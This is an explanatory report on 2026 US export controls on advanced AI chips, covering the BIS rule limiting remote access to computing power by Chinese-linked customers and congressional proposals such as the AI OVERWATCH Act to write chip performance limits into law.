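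Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a chip seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5 access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Group D:5 has 22 members, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

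Only the capacity that these companies can use counts towards the limit. An operator with 100,000 H100s stays below it if its Chinese customers have access to only 700 of them. Because TPP is a rate, the limit depends on how much capacity customers can use, not on how many months they use it.

The control covers every chip in entry 3A090 except the high-bandwidth memory in 3A090.c, according to Morrison Foerster, so it includes lower-tier 3A090.b chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) adds that no license exception applies, so a seller cannot use the 25-day notice under NAC for lower-tier chips going to such a data centre. It also notes that the control does not cover chips in American data centres, because they have never been exported. Under this rule, a Chinese company could rent any number of H100s in Virginia.

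BIS will review applications case by case but has not published the factors it will consider. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists these factors among the rule's open questions. An operator can predict from its own contracts whether it needs a licence, but has little basis for predicting whether BIS will grant one.

Under the rule, sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, however few Chinese customers the buyer has. BIS considers these countries likely places for diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports to BIS every month.

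Since 2023 sellers have needed a licence for chips that are "for" a Chinese-headquartered company. BIS now also says that this older control has always included data centres of any size where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. If an operator has 400 H100s and rents 250 of them to one Chinese firm, the control applies, although the whole site has a TPP of only 6.3 million.

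The type of review can differ even when the chips do the same work. A Chinese company that wants to own H200s abroad still faces a presumption of denial. If it rents them instead, the new control provides for case-by-case review above 12 million TPP and requires no licence below that level.

### What 12 million TPP buys

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 758 of them total 11,994,592, just under the limit, and 759 exceed it. The National Law Review uses 15,832 because it does not round down the chip's advertised speed, and at that figure 758 chips are enough to reach the limit. Either way, an operator reaches it with 95 of the usual eight-chip servers.

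The table repeats the calculation for other chips. The first row is the lower-tier chip from the earlier example, with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 800 square millimetres.

| Chip | TPP | Number that exceeds 12 million | Their combined memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-tier example (3A090.b) | 2,400 | 5,001 | Depends on the design |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 759 | about 2,600 |
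| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 759 | about 3,600 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 574 | about 3,400 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 55,000 | about 220 | about 1,800 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Does not count | No limit |

The last row shows how much a limit on total computing power still depends on the limits per chip. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes aggregate TPP as the sum for advanced chips and the equipment that contains them. The H20 falls just below the lower tier of 3A090, so an operator could apparently rent out 100,000 H20s to Chinese companies without any of them counting toward the 12 million limit. To stop operators from avoiding the limit with weaker chips, BIS would have to count chips well below the control list's current floor.

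Total TPP, like the TPP of a single chip, also leaves out memory. An operator that mainly serves chatbot users gets about twice as much memory bandwidth under the limit from H200s as from the newer B300s.

The 12 million threshold is low by the standard of earlier American rules. It is less than half of the LPP allowance, which covered purchases by companies that BIS did not consider hostile. According to the National Law Review, BIS issued guidance in May 2025 telling exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. By comparison, 95 H100 servers use about 1 megawatt.

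The limit still allows enough computing power to train a substantial model. In a year, 758 H100s provide about 6.6 million chip-hours, more than twice what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. If they worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's cluster, they would finish one such run in about five months, compared with two for DeepSeek. The limit slows a Chinese developer that rents from a single operator and makes much larger models hard to train, but it does not cut off the developer's access to computing power.

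### What sellers and operators must find out

The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows at the time of the sale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge under the EAR includes awareness that a circumstance is highly probable. A seller cannot protect itself by not asking, because BIS expects it to collect evidence of how the data centre screens its customers, including for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. If the operator will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

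The seller also has to consider its customers' customers. If a Singapore company with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 H100s and uses them to train a model for a firm in Shenzhen, BIS counts this as access "for" the Chinese firm, according to Holland & Knight.

Customers change after the chips arrive, so part of the duty falls on the operator. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, and the operator needs a licence for that switch even if it had no part in importing the chips. Jones Day notes that a seller that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about this condition. Without that notice, a data centre company in Jakarta might not expect to need a US licence to sign a new customer.

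Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". Earlier in 2026, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reported BIS guidance that genuine data centre operators that otherwise followed the EAR did not have to stop using the chips they had. The new deadline reverses that assurance. Ninety days is also short, given that BIS took more than six months over some H200 applications. The Legal 500 notes that the rule does not explain what happens to operators that apply in time but are still waiting when the deadline passes.

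The operator needs no licence if the seller reports the arrangement to BIS and the operator provides the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, videos and other content. Social media and online shopping companies benefit most. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that anything incorporating a generative model does not qualify.

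This exception is the hardest part of the rule to check. The same H100 can recommend videos in the afternoon and train a language model overnight, and an operator that rents out whole servers may see only that the chips are in use. Modern recommendation software also borrows methods from generative AI, so a company could disagree in good faith with BIS about whether its system qualifies.

### Splitting the total

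An operator can stay below 12 million TPP more easily than a chip maker can stay below a per-chip TPP limit, because the operator only has to change how it allocates servers. Operators with Chinese customers will therefore probably stop at about 750 H100s. Clustering just under the limit does less damage here than it does with a per-chip limit, because an operator just under the total supplies less than 12 million TPP to its Chinese customers, while Nvidia could sell hundreds of thousands of H20s that were each just under a per-chip limit.

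The rule deals with the obvious ways of dividing that total. It counts capacity together across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. An operator cannot put 700 H100s in each of three connected buildings and treat them as three small data centres. A Chinese group also gains nothing by renting through several subsidiaries, because the operator has to count all its covered customers together. BIS thus avoided the weakness of the LPP exception, which gave each recipient a separate allowance.

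If ten unconnected operators each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese developer, the developer has 7,000, with a TPP of about 111 million, but no single operator has reached the limit. This can happen without any of the operators knowing about the others.

How useful those chips are depends on the work. A company that runs a finished model can send each user's question to any site, so it loses almost nothing by renting from ten operators. Training one large model across ten sites is much harder because the connections between them are slow. A customer that connected the sites might turn them into linked data centres, but the operators would probably not notice, and the sellers would be even less likely to. The limit therefore restricts large training runs better than it restricts the use of models, where the H20 had already been a problem.

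Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The advice is sensible, and it shows how quickly the definition of a link will start to affect data centre design.

Sellers can get enough information to comply in simple cases. Operators bill customers for the chips they use, so a seller can ask them for the figures needed to add up TPP. Finding out who controls a customer is much harder, particularly when the customer is a new company with a borrowed address. The presumption of knowledge works against an operator that refuses to answer but not against one that gives false answers, and BIS has few officials overseas to check them. A seller also learns who the customers are only at one point in time, while the chips may stay in service for years.

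Some of the missing information may come from other governments. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. The Commerce Department has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and additions to the Entity List.

### Legal objections and early reactions

The main legal question is whether BIS may regulate a service. The 2018 export control act covers exports of goods, software and technology, and a customer who logs in to a remote server receives none of them. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, apparently because it believed it needed the new authority. Congress has not passed the bill.

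BIS has a reasonable answer for new sales, because a licence for chips going to a particular kind of data centre controls an export based on its end use, as BIS has long done. The answer is weaker for chips that an operator already owns, because BIS has to argue that the operator "transfers" a chip by accepting a new customer, although the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

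Lawyers also object to BIS's reading of the older control. The National Law Review describes it as a retroactive ban, because under that reading some of the cloud services that companies have sold since 2023 were illegal. BIS recommends that those companies report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about earlier data centre deals "contestable". An operator that relied on the advice published in 2009 and 2014 has a strong argument that it could not have known, but the 2018 act gives it few ways to make that argument in court before BIS tries to penalise it.

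The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS staff will have to interpret terms and decide licences under a text that other departments drafted.

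In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule, saying it closed a loophole that China had exploited for years. His statement that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale" to China is more accurate for Blackwell chips than for the H200, because BIS had already approved 75,000 H200s for Tencent to use inside China. Together, those chips have about 99 times the computing power at which renting abroad now requires a licence.

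BIS used its authority under the 2018 act to issue the rule without prior notice (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so industry could not comment on a draft. Early responses have come largely from law firms advising chip sellers and data centre companies, and their complaints are mostly about uncertainty. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and says the rule does not define the "significant" computing power that obliges existing operators to apply for a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies raise with BIS the 12 million figure and the method of adding up linked sites. Comments close on 19 January 2027, about four weeks before existing operators must have their licences.

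## Proposals to write the limit into law or let it move

BIS set all the AI chip limits described so far by rule or by letter, usually without asking for public comment first. Members of Congress have proposed two ways to reduce BIS's discretion. Several bills would write performance figures into law, so that officials could relax them only on terms set by Congress. The House Select Committee on China wants a limit that rises as Chinese manufacturers learn to make better chips.

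At the start of December 2026, the AI OVERWATCH Act was the closest of these proposals to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027. Congress has passed this military policy bill every year for half a century.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would require sellers to get a licence before sending a "covered" data-centre chip to any company located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill on 18 December 2025, ten days after President Trump said he would allow H200 sales.

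The bill covers every data-centre chip in 3A090 and anything "functionally equivalent". It also includes the TPP and density figures from the 2023 rule and adds three for bandwidth: 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for interconnect, or 1,700 for the two together. Intel reportedly received the same three figures by letter in April 2025. They would cover the H20 but not the L20 or L2. If the figures were in a statute, any company could check a design against them, but Nvidia could also keep designing chips just under them, like the RTX6000D.

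The bill would apparently end the use of NAC for data-centre chips going to China, because it requires a licence for each of them. Gaming chips above a TPP of 4,800 could still be exported there with 25 days' notice, because the bill excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

At least 30 days before approving a licence, Commerce would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, with the quantity, the buyer and the licence conditions. It would also have to certify that it had "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer did not support the Chinese military, intelligence or surveillance services, even indirectly. BIS can inspect so little inside China that an official who took this wording literally could hardly certify a sale to any large Chinese cloud company. The certification requirement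 may therefore restrict sales more than Congress's power to block a licence by joint resolution, which has attracted most of the attention.

That right is weak, because a joint resolution becomes law only if the President signs it or two-thirds of each chamber overrides his veto. Congress would have to finish this within 30 days to stop a sale that the President's officials wanted to approve. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates under a similar procedure. President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

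Later versions added a "restricted" class of the fastest chips, for which Commerce must refuse every licence. Senator Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April, and in June Mast offered similar text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House defence bill.

| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
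|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needed from | TPP of 4,800, lower with high density, or the bandwidth figures | Same | Same |
| No licence possible from | No such class | TPP of 21,000; TPP of 1,600 with a density of 21; or about 4,800 for chips marketed since January 2026 | Same as Senate |
| Notice to the two committees | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Who can stop a sale | Commerce, or Congress by joint resolution | Commerce | Commerce, or Congress by joint resolution |
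| Earliest change to the figures | 18 months after a required strategy report | 24 months after the report | 24 months after the report |

The 21,000 figure is the TPP ceiling from the January 2026 rule. The H200, with a TPP of 15,824 and a density of about 19.4, is under both general ceilings, so Commerce could still license it after notifying the committees. The B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that the White House rejected in 2025, would be in the restricted class because of its TPP alone.

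The date test is aimed at redesigns. A data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is restricted if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high enough density, so a company could not launch a new chip with a TPP just under 21,000 for China. But the restricted class does not depend on memory bandwidth, so a new chip with the H20's TPP and density and even faster memory would need a licence but would not be banned. This leaves a gap for chips that are good at running models, as the 2023 limits did.

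Under the two 2026 texts, BIS could not change the figures by rule alone. Officials would first have to consult the committees, update the strategy report, and find that the change would not harm national security. The interagency Operating Committee would then have to approve the change by majority vote, whereas its Commerce chair can decide a disputed licence alone. BIS could apparently tighten the limit sooner by widening control list entry 3A090, which would extend the bill's reach. The bill covers whatever 3A090 covers and does not tie that reference to the entry's wording on a particular date.

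All three texts would cancel existing licences, including those for the 879,000 chips approved by May 2026. Commerce would then have to refuse new applications until two weeks after it submitted the strategy report, a plan for winning the AI race against China. None of the texts sets a deadline for the report. An administration that wanted to resume sales could submit a short report within weeks. If an administration never submitted one, every covered chip would stay out of China and the figures would stay fixed.

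The June amendment also appears to contain a drafting error. It lengthens the notice period to 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away, but a resolution still blocks the licence only if Congress enacts it in the first 30 days.

### What the defence bill contains

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's original bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). The defence bill the House later passed had no comparable provisions. In July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced that Banks had got his version into the Senate's bill, though in November Kasanmascheff still described the ban as a proposed amendment.

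Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chairman, gave the last approval needed for the negotiated text on 3 December. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little, but the leaders had not yet released the final wording. Published summaries differ on how long the ban lasts. Eastland describes a ban on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, and WBIW gives 18 months for the July text, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the updated bill would ban the most advanced chips permanently. Both descriptions would fit a ban with no end date whose figures officials could revise after 18 months. Neither account mentions the joint resolution, which was only in the House texts.

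The package also includes language against renting advanced chips to Chinese AI companies abroad, which overlaps with BIS's November rule. The separate Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, and Banks presents his bill as writing the President's policy into law. But a later president, or Trump if he changed his mind, could then undo the policy only under the conditions Congress set.

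### A freeze, American buyers first, and prior approval

The SAFE Chips Act would have frozen the rules as they stood just before the H200 decision. Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced it on 4 December 2025 as *S. 3374* (U.S. Senate, 2025). For at least 30 months, Commerce would have had to refuse buyers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea licences for any chip more powerful than those it then licensed (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2025). In practice, that meant any chip more powerful than the H20 and AMD's MI308, including the H200.

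Commerce would have no sales above the limit to approve, so Congress would not be notified of individual sales or able to object to them. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the executive could change the figures as it saw fit after 30 months, but Commerce would have to brief Congress a month before a change took effect. In May 2026, LegiList's page *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* still listed the bill's referral to the Senate Banking Committee as the latest action. By then, Ricketts and two of his co-sponsors, Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen, had signed on to the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act, which would allow the H200 but bar faster chips.

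The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act* (2025) would have required companies seeking a licence to export advanced AI chips to a country of concern to certify that American buyers had priority. The main check was the seller's own statement to the licensing agency, and a shortage at home could hold up a sale whatever the chip's performance. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). Eastland writes that Nvidia had led the lobbying against the measure with White House support. The January 2026 rule took up the idea by requiring sellers to show that exports would not delay American orders.

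Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced H.R. 5022 in August 2025. According to Congress.wiki, the bill would allow an advanced chip to go to China only if Commerce approved the sale and Congress then passed a joint resolution allowing that shipment. If Congress did nothing, the sale would fail, whereas under Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act it would go ahead. Because Congress rarely finds time to legislate on single transactions, H.R. 5022 would amount to a ban with narrow exceptions.

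### A limit tied to what China can make

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended renewed H20 sales in July 2025, he pointed out that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The House Select Committee on China (2025) objected to measuring a chip against American technology, because the fourth-best American chip gets faster every year whether or not China's chips improve. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above current Chinese capability.

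He developed the idea, a "rolling technical threshold", in an August letter (House Select Committee on China, 2025). American companies could sell chips marginally better than the best that China could produce "at scale", and exports would have to keep China's total AI computing power to 10 per cent of America's (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, 2025).

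The first part is meant to take customers from Chinese chip makers while giving China little that it could not soon make itself. Commerce used similar reasoning about computers in the 1990s, when it wanted the limit just above what buyers could get from other countries. The second part is needed because a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

Huawei's Ascend 910C shows how much the first part depends on what officials choose to measure. In September 2025 Huawei published a speed for it of 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and a memory bandwidth of 3,200 gigabytes per second. Its TPP is therefore

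800 × 16 = 12,800

In his letters, Moolenaar refers to a slight or marginal improvement. If officials took that to mean 10 per cent, the limits would be 14,080 for TPP and 3,520 for memory bandwidth. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of 15,824, with memory bandwidths of about 3,400 and 4,800 respectively. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000.

| Basis of the limit | Limit | H20 | H100 | H200 |
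|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C's TPP plus 10% | 14,080 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| 910C's TPP plus 25% | 16,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 910C's memory bandwidth plus 10% | 3,520 | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Half the 910C's TPP plus 10% | 7,040 | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Half the 910C's memory bandwidth plus 10% | 1,760 | Refused | Refused | Refused |

With the same Huawei chip and the same margin, a limit based on TPP would let China buy the H20 but not the H100, and a limit based on memory would do the reverse. Applying both limits would rule out the H20, H100 and H200. The size of the margin matters as much as the choice of measure. The H200 would pass the TPP limit with a margin of 25 per cent but would need 50 per cent to pass the memory limit.

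The two rows at half performance reflect the words "at scale". The 910C joins two processors in one package, and officials might decide that Chinese factories could make only the single-processor equivalent in large numbers. Moolenaar himself, of the House Select Committee on China, said in December 2025 that the evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea (*Moolenaar*, 2025). If that is right, the 910C's specifications are weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

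Published shipment figures do not settle the question. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes the new bills, puts Huawei's shipments of AI chips in China at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Shipments can include chips made with imported or stockpiled parts, and the total doesn't show how many were the 910C. DeepSeek's reported difficulty in getting Huawei chips suggests that demand far exceeded supply.

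Volume matters even more for the second part of the proposal. If all 572,000 chips had been 910Cs, they would have added about 7.3 billion TPP. The American chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 total about 15.4 billion TPP, more than twice as much. To keep those approvals within 10 per cent of American computing power, the United States would need at least 154 billion TPP, or about 9.7 million H100s, even if China had no other AI chips. Officials could estimate the American total from sales records, but they would have to guess much of the Chinese total, including smuggled chips.

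No version of the AI OVERWATCH Act adopts the moving limit, although Moolenaar co-sponsored Mast's original bill. But the Act's strategy report would supply some of the evidence needed for a moving limit. The report must compare Chinese and American chip production and judge whether China would slow its own efforts if it could buy American chips. In 2026, Chinese officials held back imports of the H200, a better chip, while their own industry grew, which bears on that judgement and on Moolenaar's hope of keeping China dependent.

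### Objections and replies

Critics of a statutory limit say it will be out of date before Congress can change it. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data-centre chips, the top speed rises about 2.6-fold in 24 months and 3.4-fold in 30. A fixed figure would cover more and more ordinary products, as the early computer limits did.

A Townhall article cites export controls on satellites as a warning. Its writer voted for the 1998 law that put American commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He says foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites with no American parts as "ITAR-free", a reference to those rules. Congress did not let the President move commercial satellites back to the ordinary export rules until the defence act for fiscal 2013.

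The bill's scope partly addresses this objection. The satellite rules also covered sales to allies, while the AI OVERWATCH Act's licence requirement covers companies from a short list of hostile countries, so a European cloud company would have less reason to avoid American chips. The sponsors could also argue that the limits are meant to stay fixed as chips improve, because a ceiling that rose with Nvidia's products would let China buy faster chips too. That argument supports the ban on the fastest chips, but it is a weaker defence of the lower licensing thresholds, because Commerce would still have to notify Congress about chips that had become slow by current standards.

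A moving limit avoids that problem but relies on estimates that each side can skew to suit its policy. A Townhall writer who wants fewer controls stresses how much Huawei is shipping, while Moolenaar, who opposed the H200 sales, argued that Chinese production was weak. Nvidia would gain from a high estimate of Huawei's chips, and so might Chinese buyers, because a Huawei datasheet that overstated performance would raise the limit on what they could import. A defender could reply that officials already make such comparisons when they decide licences, and that publishing a figure each year would at least open the comparisons to challenge. Sellers would also have a fixed limit to design to between updates, although Nvidia's lead times are long enough that the limit could change before a chip was ready.

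The dispute over congressional notice began within weeks of Mast's bill. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that the activist Laura Loomer said the bill would give Congress a veto, and that a Democratic House could then "greenlight" sales to China. David Sacks, the White House adviser, endorsed a post accusing the bill of limiting the President's authority. Loomer's second claim misreads the bill, which would let Congress block a licence but not grant one. Blocking a licence would also normally require the President's agreement. Mast called the criticism Nvidia's lobbying talking points.

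Supporters answer that Congress already reviews weapons sales in this way. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, notes that the process dates from 1976. Arms sales are usually made between governments, though, while a chip order is one company's contract. Even a failed resolution could expose a named customer to a month of public debate. The June amendment allows a resolution to disclose only the chips, the quantity and the buyer, but naming the buyer would probably cause the trouble.

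The timing of the bills' gains in late 2026 gives some support to the worry about politics. According to Lau and colleagues, the chip provisions gained momentum after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, following a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of the cloud company Megaspeed. The limits on H200 exports had not changed in the meantime. But Congress also had reasons to worry about the sales themselves. A New York Times investigation of 7 November found that officials had approved companies with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military, and Mast released the licence records on 19 November. Regular notice would have given the two committees the buyers' names before approval, even if they could not block the sales.

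Industry mainly wants rules that don't change. A Townhall article warns that the bills would add "cost and uncertainty" and push customers towards other suppliers, and Nvidia has complained to investors about changing controls. A statute would address part of that complaint. If the bandwidth limits had been law in 2023, Nvidia would have known before building any H20s that they needed a licence, and would probably have avoided the $4.5 billion charge.

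The AI OVERWATCH Act would make refusals more predictable than approvals. A company could know years ahead that it could not sell a chip with a TPP of 30,000 to China, but to sell an H200 it would need a licence, then a certificate, then a month or two of congressional review. BIS could also still restrict chips below the bill's figures by writing to individual companies. The bill would cancel every existing licence on the day of enactment, which would formally be a larger shock than the 2025 letters, though Nvidia had already stopped shipping the H200.

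Nvidia seems to care about both where a rule sets the limit and how long the rule lasts. At the 3 December hearing, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, Eastland reports. Huang, who had just said that the best chips should go to American companies, replied that he did not know the details of the bill.
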